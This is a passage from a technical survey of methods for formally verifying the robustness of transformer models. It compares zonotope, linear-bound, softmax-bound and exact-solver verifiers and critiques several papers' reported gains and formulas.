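This removes the multiplication, and with it the impossible combination of values that let an attention weight reach 3.69 in the earlier example. If two scores lie between −1 and 1, their difference lies between −2 and 2. The sum then lies between $1 + e^{-2}$ and $1 + e^2$, so even plain interval arithmetic limits the weight to between 0.12 and 0.88, which is the true range.

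The zonotope also computes the differences exactly. If a perturbation raises both scores by the same amount, its noise variables cancel in $a_j - a_i$, and the weights correctly stay the same.

The exponential and the reciprocal still need relaxations, and giving the upper and lower lines equal slopes makes these loose. The lower line for the exponential must stay positive, which on the range from −1 to 1 requires a slope below 1. The upper line must have the same slope and reach the curve at the right end of the range, so its value at −1 is at least 0.72, about twice the true value of 0.37.

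These relaxations also break a fact that the verifier could use. True attention weights add up to 1, but their relaxed versions may not, since each has its own error. Suppose two weights come out as

$$p_1 = 0.5 + 0.2z_1 + 0.05z_2, \qquad p_2 = 0.5 - 0.2z_1 + 0.05z_3.$$

If both tokens have a value of 1, the attention output should be exactly 1, but here it ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. DeepT therefore adds the constraint that the attention weights sum to 1. This forces $z_3 = -z_2$, and substituting that into $p_2$ makes the output exactly 1 again. The step is sound because it removes only combinations that the softmax cannot produce. If the two errors had weights of 0.05 and 0.02 instead, the constraint would also limit $z_2$ to between −0.4 and 0.4, which tightens the bounds on every other quantity that depends on it.

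*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), which studies learned controllers, starts from the same score differences. It writes the sum of exponentials as nested functions of one variable and bounds each in turn. All the softmax outputs use the same noise variables, so the shared parts cancel when the verifier subtracts one output from another to find the margin. The paper claims that the literature has no sound treatment of the softmax for whole sets of inputs. DeepT's abstract, written five years earlier, lists the softmax among the operations DeepT handles, so the claim can hold at most for polynomial zonotopes.

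### Noise variables and memory

Every relaxation adds a noise variable, and attention requires many relaxations. In a sentence of 32 tokens, each position has 32 attention weights, and computing each weight takes the exponentials of 31 score differences. Each head therefore computes 31,744 exponentials, compared with 1,024 in the usual form of the softmax. With four heads, one layer could add about 127,000 noise variables. If the hidden size is 256, the layer outputs 8,192 numbers, and storing a coefficient for every noise variable in each number would take about 4 gigabytes. The next layer would have to carry all of these variables and add its own.

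DeepT limits the number of noise variables by keeping those with the largest weights and replacing the rest as it goes. For each number in the layer, it adds up the absolute weights of the discarded variables and uses the total as the weight of one new variable that appears only in that number. Each number keeps the same range, but the verifier loses some information about how the numbers vary together. For example, $u = 3 + z_1 + 0.1z_2$ and $v = 1 + z_1 + 0.1z_2$ always differ by exactly 2. After the verifier discards $z_2$, each has a separate error of up to 0.1, so the verifier can only show that the difference is between 1.8 and 2.2.

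The number of variables to keep is therefore a setting, and a higher number gives tighter bounds but uses more memory. The verifier would be reduced to interval arithmetic if it discarded all of them, and deep models would not fit on a graphics card if it kept them all. The instructions for the published code, *DeepT*, specify a card with 11 gigabytes of memory to run the fast version and the linear-bound baseline, and 24 gigabytes to reproduce every experiment. Presumably the precise dot products account for much of the difference.

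### How much larger the certified radii are

DeepT's published code uses CROWN-BaF, the linear-bound verifier, as its baseline. The code covers both embedding perturbations within an $\ell_p$ ball and synonym substitutions, and includes an example that certifies a six-layer transformer against an $\ell_2$ perturbation. The deepest model in Shi and colleagues' experiments had three layers.

DeepT's reported 28-fold increase in average certified radius cannot apply to models of every depth. On the one-layer Yelp classifier, the baseline, CROWN-BaF, already certified 48% of the upper bound, so any other sound verifier can improve on it by a factor of at most about 2. The following table applies the same calculation to the other models of Shi and colleagues, for one perturbed word and the $\ell_2$ norm.

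| Layers | Yelp: largest possible improvement | SST: largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 7 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 14 times | 3.4 times |

An improvement by a factor of 28 is possible only if the baseline certifies less than 4% of the true radius. On Yelp, the share it certified halved from two layers to three. If it kept halving, it would fall below 4% at four layers and below 1% at six. The largest gains therefore very probably come from deeper models, where the linear bounds certify very little of the true radius, and a user with a one-layer classifier can expect a much smaller gain. This is an inference from other trained models, not a measurement of DeepT at each depth.

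A ratio also doesn't show how large the radius is. If the linear-bound verifier certifies a radius of 0.0005 on a deep model, a radius 28 times as large is 0.014. That is still small compared with the distance in the Yelp models, where the nearest word that changed the prediction was about 1 away.

### GPT-2

A sentiment classifier chooses between two classes, while a GPT model chooses the next token from a large vocabulary, so robustness means that the predicted token's score stays above the scores of all the others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to this problem in GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens). It tests the same construction on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters.

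Unlike DeepT, the method builds its zonotopes from the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Near the original input, the Jacobian turns a small change in the embeddings into an approximate change in the scores, and this linear part fits directly into a zonotope. The rest of the change comes from the network's curvature and goes into an error term. The method estimates this term from sampled inputs and multiplies it by a safety factor, whereas DeepT encloses such errors with a proven bound at every operation.

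Computing the Jacobian for all 50,257 token scores would take too long, so the method builds the zonotope for a limited number of them. These scores share noise variables, so a change that raises the scores of the predicted token and its rivals together cancels when the verifier compares them. A guarantee over the whole vocabulary also requires bounds on the remaining scores.

The tests on GPT-2 used 50 samples at each of three perturbation sizes. At a size of 0.002 and with a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified the next token in 54% of the samples. But an attack changed the prediction in two certified cases, so the method is not sound. Raising the safety factor to 2 removed the false certificates and lowered the certification rate to 40%. With this larger factor, none of the 450 combinations of sample and size tested across both models and all three sizes produced a false certificate.

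That is good evidence that the estimate is usually large enough, but it doesn't make the certificates proofs. If one in ten certificates were false, a group of 20 would still contain no false ones about 12% of the time. An attack can also miss a harmful input. Sampling can also miss large errors, so the largest error among the sampled points may be well below the largest error in the whole set. The embeddings of a 10-token prompt have 7,680 coordinates, and no practical number of samples covers that space.

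The certified property is also narrow. It covers the prediction of one next token, so an answer of 100 tokens would need 100 certificates. It covers replacing one token with another only if their embeddings lie within 0.002 of each other. It would be more relevant to small numerical disturbances inside the model, such as those from storing its embeddings at lower precision.

The model in DeepT's published example is far smaller than GPT-2, but DeepT's certificates are proofs. Enclosing every operation in all 12 layers of GPT-2 would restore soundness, but the enclosures would widen at each layer, and the verifier would have to discard many more noise variables to fit in memory. The certified radius might then fall well below 0.002. Model size is therefore a poor measure of progress in verification unless it is reported with the perturbation set, the success rate and a proof that the bounds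 hold.

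## Tighter bounds on dot products and on the softmax

Other researchers have kept the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues instead of switching to zonotopes. They have tightened the two loosest relaxations in attention, which are the plane that bounds each product from below and the bounds on the separate steps of the softmax.

### Two planes under one product

On the square where $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, Shi and colleagues bound $xy$ from below by the plane $-x-y-1$, which is 4 too low at the corner $(1, 1)$. The plane $x+y-1$ is also a valid lower bound, because $xy-(x+y-1)=(1-x)(1-y)$ is never negative on the square, but it is 4 too low at the opposite corner, $(-1, -1)$.

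The product lies above both planes, so it also lies above whichever plane is higher at each point:

$$xy \;\ge\; \max(-x-y-1,\; x+y-1) = |x+y| - 1.$$

| Point $(x, y)$ | Product | $-x-y-1$ | $x+y-1$ | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

Using the maximum of the two planes instead of a single plane reduces the largest gap from 4 to 1 and the average gap from 1 to one third. No convex lower bound is tighter, because this one equals the product at all four corners and consists of two flat triangles between them.

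A verifier that propagates linear bounds can't use the maximum of the two planes directly, because the maximum changes slope at the line $x+y=0$. Continuing the calculation separately with each plane would take $2^{64}$ calculations for an attention score made of 64 products, one for each combination of planes. Liu and colleagues therefore look for a single plane that combines both.

### Writing the maximum as a ReLU

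Their verifier, BuFFeT, uses the identity

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

If $b$ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. In the example, the maximum becomes $-x-y-1+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+2y)$. The verifier can now relax this ReLU like any other. Because the ReLU is added, the bound needs only its lower line, which can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This gives

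$$xy \;\ge\; (2\alpha - 1)(x+y) - 1.$$

A slope of 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and a slope of 1 gives the other plane. A slope of one half gives the constant −1, the same bound as interval arithmetic on this square. Upper bounds work the same way, with the smaller of two upper planes written as $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

The best slope depends on how the network uses the product. Suppose the score difference is $1.5 + 0.5x + 0.5y + xy$. Its true minimum is 0.5, at $(1, -1)$ for instance, so the prediction is safe. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5, a slope of 1 gives −2.5, and interval arithmetic gives −0.5, so none of the three proves the prediction safe. With a slope of one quarter, the terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5.

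The simpler of BuFFeT's two versions, r-BuFFeT, compares the negative and positive parts of the input range to choose a slope of 0 or 1, as CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. It therefore always picks one of the two original planes.

This rule produces a tie in the example, because the ReLU's input $2x+2y$ ranges from −4 to 4 and the two parts are equally long. The same happens on every other rectangle if the verifier computes the range from the limits on the two factors, as the published formula does. The input then runs from $-w$ to $w$, where $w$ is the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. Since r-BuFFeT's measured radii differ from the baseline's, they must depend on how the code breaks ties or on ranges that it computes in some other way.

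The other version, o-BuFFeT, optimizes the slopes. The idea comes from α-CROWN, which extends CROWN by optimizing the slopes of its relaxations instead of fixing them by a rule. The verifier starts with some set of slopes, computes a lower bound on the score difference, and uses automatic differentiation to find how the bound would change with each slope. Adam, an optimizer widely used to train neural networks, then adjusts all the slopes together. This repeats until the bound is positive or the verifier runs out of steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid plane, so the result is sound wherever the optimizer stops.

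### What BuFFeT gains and what it costs

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with a baseline, CROWN-BaF, on 10 sentiment classifiers. Eight are ordinary transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512, trained on SST or Yelp. The other two are TinyBERT models, one for each dataset, with four layers, 12 heads and a hidden size of 312. For each model, they searched for the largest certified $\ell_1$ radius in each of 140 tasks with one perturbed word.

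With one layer, the new planes made little difference. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the radii were up to about 2.7 times as large as the baseline's. These figures are maximums, so typical gains are smaller. The growth in gains with depth is consistent with how looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

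In one task, on a three-layer Yelp model, o-BuFFeT certified a smaller radius than the baseline. A verifier can avoid this by starting with every slope at 0, which reproduces the baseline, and keeping its best result. Liu and colleagues propose starting from the baseline's slopes as future work. In one run that they plot, o-BuFFeT started from random slopes and took about 600 steps to overtake the baseline.

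The following table gives the average time per task in seconds, on two A6000 graphics cards.

| Model | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.1 | 1.8 | 102 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

Across all 10 models, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline. At 974 seconds per word, certifying each word of a 32-token sentence in turn would take almost nine hours. The ratio doesn't grow with depth, because each optimization step takes about as long as one run of the baseline and the number of steps stays roughly constant.

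### The same planes from another direction

In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same family of planes by asking what makes a bound good. Shi and colleagues chose their plane because no other plane has a smaller average gap over the rectangle. But on the square from −1 to 1, the product averages 0 and every plane $(2\alpha-1)(x+y)-1$ averages −1, so they all have an average gap of 1 and the average gap can't be used to choose among them.

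A robustness proof depends on the gap at the input where the score difference is smallest. A verifier can't find that input directly, so Huang and colleagues leave the mixture of the two planes adjustable and optimize it by gradient descent, as o-BuFFeT does. The optimization can target the final score difference or narrower ranges at each intermediate layer.

They also derive adjustable planes from a curved bound. On the same square, this bound is

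$$xy \;\ge\; \tfrac12 (x+y)^2 - 1.$$

The quadratic $\tfrac12(x+y)^2 - 1$ is a valid lower bound on $xy$ over the square $[-1,1]^2$ because the gap between them, $1 - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, is never negative there. The quadratic is convex, so any plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound, and the optimizer can move the point of contact. However, the tangent plane with slope $s$ is $s(x+y) - 1 - \tfrac12 s^2$, while mixing the two original planes, $x+y-1$ and $-x-y-1$, gives $s(x+y) - 1$ for any $s$ between −1 and 1. The mixture is higher by $\tfrac12 s^2$, so the tangent plane is looser unless $s$ is 0. Rescaling the two variables gives the same result for every rectangle.

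The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. Huang and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four heads and a hidden size of 256, and perturbed 60 word positions on Yelp and 50 on SST. The mixed planes gave a larger average radius than the tangent planes in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and norm. The table compares the mixed planes with the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues for the $\ell_2$ norm.

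| Model | Fixed planes | Mixed planes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.307 | 0.323 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.211 | 0.221 | 5% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.130 | 0.142 | 9% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.466 | 0.468 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.329 | 0.336 | 2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.271 | 0.279 | 3% |

The improvement is consistent but small. The certified radius was larger in more than 85% of cases, often by a few percent. The paper's introduction instead describes the result as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, which is not what the experiment measured. On three-layer models, the optimized verifier took up to 100 seconds to check one radius, compared with up to 21 seconds for the baseline. The search for a certified radius needs about 15 checks, so one word can take 25 minutes instead of about five.

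### Bounding the whole softmax at once

The early verifiers replace each piece of the softmax with linear bounds before combining the pieces. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the bounds curved until the end, requiring only that the lower bound be convex and the upper bound concave. A tangent plane to either is then a valid linear bound, and the verifier has to linearize only once.

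They build the curved bounds in two ways. The first uses the usual decomposition into exponentials and a reciprocal. For the lower bound on a weight, it replaces the exponentials in the denominator with straight lines but keeps the reciprocal exact. The second bounds the logarithm of the weight, which is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and then exponentiates the result.

In the earlier example of two tokens with scores between −1 and 1, the true weight of the first token is 0.5 when the scores are equal. The bounds at that point are as follows.

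| Bound on the weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, curved | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm, curved | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound of 0.912 is looser than the constant bound of 0.881, which the weight can never exceed with these score limits. In simulations with 16 tokens, Wei and colleagues found that the linear upper bound could be more than 10 times as far from the true weight as the constant bound when the token's weight was small and the score ranges were wide.

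They prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the other curved upper bound, and that both are at least as tight as the linear one. For lower bounds, they prove the same order only for two tokens. With more tokens, they use two logarithmic lower bounds. One uses the differences between every score and that of the token with the highest expected score, and it works better when a single token receives most of the attention.

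Wei and colleagues tested the tangent planes on three image classifiers with self-attention, trained with adversarial examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The perturbation set allowed each pixel to change by 4, 5 or 6 steps on a scale of 256. The table gives the share of the first 500 test images certified with the earlier linear bounds and with the best of the new ones.

| Network | 4 steps: earlier | 4 steps: new | 6 steps: earlier | 6 steps: new |
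|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0% | 84.0% | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 84.6% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large | 42.0% | 70.8% | 1.6% | 11.6% |

These large gains came from changing one operation, which shows that the softmax relaxation was a main obstacle in these networks. The same change made little difference on a text transformer trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The best new bound certified at most 2.2 percentage points more sentences than the old one, and at the two smallest perturbation sizes all the bounds certified the same share. The benefit of a tighter softmax bound therefore depends heavily on the model and the perturbation set.

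No single version was best on every image. Across all networks and perturbation sizes, the best version overall certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and at least one of the four certified 2,628. All the bounds are valid, so a verifier can run several and accept a proof from any of them.

### GaLileo and a problem with its formula

In *GaLileo*, Zhang and colleagues construct a linear bound on the softmax without a curved bound in between. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so flipping the signs of the other scores gives a function that rises in every variable. The lower plane then starts at the corner where all the variables, and therefore the weight, are smallest.

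GaLileo chooses the plane's slope in each direction separately, holding the other variables at their lowest values. It compares the slope of the softmax at the corner with its average slope along the edge and takes the smaller one. This is fast because it needs only $2n$ cases for $n$ tokens, while an obvious extension of earlier relaxations would distinguish three cases per variable, and so up to $3^n$ combinations.

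However, the published formula can give a lower bound that is higher than the true value. If the first of two tokens has a score between 0 and 1 and the second has a score between −1 and 0, the first token's weight is smallest when both scores are 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising the first score to 1 increases the weight by 0.231, and so does lowering the second to −1. The slope at the corner is 0.25, so the formula uses the smaller value, 0.231, in both directions. With both changes, the plane gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962, but the true weight is 0.881. The bound is too high because the formula adds the two increases, although the weight levels off as it approaches 1.

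The code may compute the slopes differently, and many of the reported radii may be correct. But the radii are not established certificates unless someone resolves the discrepancy. The abstract's gain of up to 3.24 times also does not appear in the paper's comparisons with CROWN-BaF, where the largest ratio is 2.91.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with 3 and 6 layers on both datasets and with 12 layers on SST, with hidden sizes from 128 to 512. They compared the radii for 10 test sentences per model. On SST, GaLileo's radii were 1.00 to 1.38 times as large as those of CROWN-BaF. On Yelp, they were 1.13 to 1.33 times as large with 3 layers and 1.45 to 2.91 times as large with 6. The running times were similar. The radii for the deepest models were still tiny. For a 12-layer SST model with a hidden size of 128, the average $\ell_2$ radius rose from 0.0037 to 0.0047.

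They also perturbed up to five words at once, choosing the words with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the reported $\ell_2$ radius was 0.149 for two words and 0.047 for five. The average for a single word was 0.337, but that average includes less sensitive words, so only part of the drop comes from perturbing more words at once.

### The exact worst case by sorting

All the softmax bounds so far are on the attention weights. But the network uses these weights only to average the values, so a verifier needs lower and upper bounds on that average. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds it directly.

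Consider three tokens with values 1, 0 and −1, and let every score lie between −1 and 1. Each attention weight can then be anything from 0.063 to 0.787. To bound the average from above, a verifier that treats the weights separately gives the first token the largest possible weight and the last token the smallest:

$$0.787 \cdot 1 - 0.063 \cdot 1 = 0.724.$$

No choice of scores gives this number, because the first weight reaches 0.787 only when the middle token's score is −1, and the last weight falls to 0.063 only when that score is 1.

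Raising one score while the others stay fixed pulls the average towards that token's value. If the value is above the average of the other tokens, the average rises throughout the score's interval, and if it is below, the average falls throughout. The extremes therefore always occur with each score at one end of its interval, which leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens. The average is highest when the tokens with the largest values have high scores and the rest have low scores, so only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown. After sorting the values, the verifier can find the true maximum by trying just $K+1$ cut-offs, which is four in the example.

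| Values of the tokens with score 1 | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.680 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.405 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 0 |

The exact maximum of this average is 0.680. If a classifier's score difference were 0.7 minus this average, the exact maximum would give a lower bound of 0.020, enough to prove the prediction safe, while bounding the weights separately would give −0.024, which is not enough. For 128 tokens, the verifier tries 129 cut-offs instead of $2^{128}$ combinations.

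The result is exact when the values are fixed and the score intervals are independent, so no bound that uses score intervals alone can be tighter. In a real attention layer the values also vary, so the complete verifier, Vertex-CROWN, uses each value's lower limit to find the smallest average. This is sound because attention weights are never negative, but it ignores any connection between a token's score and its value. For models with further layers after attention, the verifier also runs ordinary CROWN and keeps the better bound for each rival class.

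Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models that treat each patch of an image as a token. The table gives the share of correctly classified MNIST images that are certified robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
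| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are largest on the easy task of telling a 0 from a 1. With all ten digits, both methods leave most images uncertified. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.02$ of a model with a complete attention block was 5.6% with CROWN and 14.0% with the combined verifier.

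On selected small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN, which solves one step exactly, performed about as well as α-CROWN, which optimizes the relaxations of the whole network. Vertex-CROWN did better with larger perturbations and larger blocks, and ran 30 to 100 times faster. It also ran much faster than a verifier that splits the problem into subproblems.

A further test used synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens to compare the exact method with the logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues. With four tokens, the exact method certified 18.0% of cases and the logarithmic bounds certified 12.8%. With 32 or more tokens, neither method certified any, although the exact method always gave the tighter bound. The exact method adds no error at the softmax step once the values and score intervals are fixed, so a more precise softmax formula could not have certified these cases. Certifying them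 would require more information about which scores and values can occur together.

### Which methods have been compared

Each paper compares its bounds mainly with older ones. The table lists the methods that researchers have run on the same models or the same synthetic problems.

| Method | Compared with |
|---|---|
| BuFFeT | CROWN-BaF; the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on one model |
| Mixed planes of Huang and colleagues | The fixed planes of Shi and colleagues |
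| Curved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues | Earlier linear softmax bounds |
| GaLileo | CROWN-BaF; DeepT |
| Vertex-Softmax | CROWN; α-CROWN; the bounds of Wei and colleagues; a reimplementation of GaLileo |

None of these papers compares BuFFeT with the verifier of Huang and colleagues, although both optimize the same planes. None of them compares either verifier with DeepT, GaLileo or Vertex-Softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi wrote their own version of GaLileo because the original code is not public, and they tested it only on synthetic problems with up to 16 tokens.

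Comparing radii across papers can't fill these gaps. For three-layer Yelp classifiers with four heads and a hidden size of 256, the linear-bound baseline gives an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.072 in the original experiments, 0.125 in Zhang and colleagues' and 0.130 in Huang and colleagues'. The choice of trained model and test sentences apparently changes the radius by far more than the 9% that Huang and colleagues gained with better planes.

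On three-layer Yelp models with a hidden size of 128, Zhang and colleagues report average $\ell_2$ radii of 0.137 for CROWN-BaF and 0.194 for DeepT. With six layers, the radii are 0.0056 and 0.088. If both verifiers ran on the same trained models, as the matching sizes suggest, DeepT's average radius went from 1.4 times CROWN-BaF's to about 16 times. These results don't depend on GaLileo's formula, and they support the view that zonotopes help most in deeper models. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT does not outperform the method of Shi and colleagues, but they may mean the fully backward version of that method, which is slower and tighter than CROWN-BaF.

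Tighter bounds on dot products and on the softmax can also be combined. Liu and colleagues tested this on a three-layer SST model at a fixed perturbation size. The logarithmic softmax bounds raised the lower bound on the score difference by 1.2% on average, o-BuFFeT by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods remove different errors. It is small, but testing at a fixed perturbation size may hide part of the benefit, because even a perfect verifier would gain little if the ball is so small that the baseline is already nearly exact.

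## Exact answers for toy transformers

The verifiers described so far return bounds, and the gap between a bound and the true worst case is usually unknown. For some very small transformers, researchers have found exact answers by changing either the architecture or the question. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replacing the softmax with a function that an exact solver can handle. They then computed true robustness radii instead of certified lower bounds.

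### Sparsemax attention

The replacement is sparsemax, which maps the scores to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. To compute it, the network subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$p_i = \max(a_i - \tau,\; 0).$$

The threshold is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, it is 0.25, which gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

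Sparsemax contains no exponentials, and each weight is a linear function of the scores as long as the set of tokens with positive weights stays the same. In the example, the first weight equals $(1 + a_1 - a_2)/2$ until the third token's weight becomes positive or the second's falls to zero. A solver therefore only has to determine, for each token, whether its weight is positive.

### Searching for the nearest harmful input

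Most verifiers fix a ball and bound the score difference inside it. Liao and colleagues instead search for the closest input that changes the prediction:

$$\min_{X'} \lVert X' - X \rVert_p \quad \text{such that } X' \text{ gets a wrong class and } \lVert X' - X \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

Exact verification can treat every number the network computes as a variable and every operation as a constraint. Multiplications by fixed weights give linear constraints, and each ReLU whose input could have either sign needs a yes-or-no variable. The attention scores and weighted sums multiply two variables together, so they give quadratic constraints. Together, these form a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, a standard type of optimization problem with existing commercial solvers.

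For sparsemax, the program first sorts the scores, with yes-or-no variables that assign each score to a place in the order. Let $a_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest score. It gets a positive weight exactly when

$$\rho_k = 1 + k\,a_{(k)} - \sum_{j \le k} a_{(j)}$$

is positive. In the example, these values are 1, 0.5 and −2.5, so two tokens get positive weights. A yes-or-no variable $\zeta_k$ records the sign through two inequalities:

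$$\rho_k \le \zeta_k, \qquad -\rho_k + 10^{-6} \le M(1 - \zeta_k).$$

The first inequality forces $\rho_k$ to be at most 0 when $\zeta_k$ is 0, and the second forces $\rho_k$ to be at least $10^{-6}$ when $\zeta_k$ is 1. The constant $M$ must be large enough to allow every possible value of $\rho_k$, but a smaller $M$ makes the problem easier to solve, so Liao and colleagues derive the smallest safe value. One more quadratic constraint then determines the threshold $\tau$. Because the encoding leaves out values of $\rho_k$ between 0 and $10^{-6}$, and the solver rounds, the answers are exact only up to a small numerical tolerance.

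Two heuristics speed up the search. The first computes tight ranges for the attention weights before the solver starts. A token's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the other scores are at their upper limits, and largest in the opposite case. These ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1.

The second heuristic divides the ball into shells and searches them from the inside out. This helps because harmful inputs are often close to the original, and the solver works with much narrower ranges in a small ball than in a large one. The closest harmful input in the first shell that contains any is also the closest overall. If the solver runs out of time, the shells it has already cleared still give a certified radius.

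### A lane departure model

The application was a warning system that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, in which direction and when. Its input is one second of driving data, split into 10 time steps. Each time step is a token with 14 features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The networks had about 1,600 neurons, and the verified transformer had one layer with two attention heads. As in Shi and colleagues' models, its layer normalization did not divide by the standard deviation.

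Liao and colleagues let only the last time step vary. Even so, the program had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. The table gives solving times for five inputs with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristics | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| Ranges for attention weights | 950 | 2,937 |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
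| Both, with shells of width 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

Together the heuristics made the search about 10 times faster. The true speedup is probably larger, because without them the solver hit its one-hour limit on some inputs. Five inputs are too few to tell which shell width is best.

Exact radii allow a fair comparison of architectures, because loose bounds can't make a radius look small. Liao and colleagues compared the transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size, in which ordinary layers replaced attention. The transformer was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%. It had the larger $\ell_1$ radius on 26 of 60 inputs and the feed-forward network on 32, with 2 ties. This is no evidence of a difference in robustness, since 58 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly about half the time.

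A second test used five trained networks of each type and checked each network on 20 inputs with a radius of 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. This is stronger evidence, but two fragile transformers could account for all 31 failures, and the test covers only one task.

The results for sparsemax networks do not carry over to a softmax network trained on the same data, although the two types were about equally accurate. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for a single softmax attention head. Later work has applied branch and bound directly to softmax attention in small vision transformers.

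### Proofs that use an understanding of the weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the softmax and proves lower bounds on the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right. The transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, a hidden size of 32 and no feed-forward part. The 151 trained models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

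These proofs bound accuracy over all inputs, not robustness around one input. There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a proof of 95% accuracy allows for about 840,000 errors. Only 252 lists differ from a given list in one position, so the model could be wrong on all of them.

Each proof consists of an argument and a computation. The argument shows that the computation gives a lower bound on accuracy for any weights in this architecture, and the researchers run the computation on one model's weights. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. The longest proof is brute force, which runs the model on every list and gives the exact accuracy. It takes about $2^{47}$ operations, and adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of cases by 64.

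To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect. On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 when a number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. In the list 9, 7, 3, 10, the 10 gets about 76% of the attention. In the list 9, 9, 9, 10, it gets about 53%.

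The first shorter proof checks only simplified lists with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues use the convexity of the softmax to show that if a model is right on all the simplified lists made from a list's values, it is right on the list itself. The proof therefore has to check at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of values, which takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The proved accuracy falls to 95.3%, because the proof counts a list as wrong if the model gets any of its simplified lists wrong.

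Even shorter proofs consider only two values at a time and bound the parts of the model separately.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All lists | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Three values at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Two values at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Two values at a time, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

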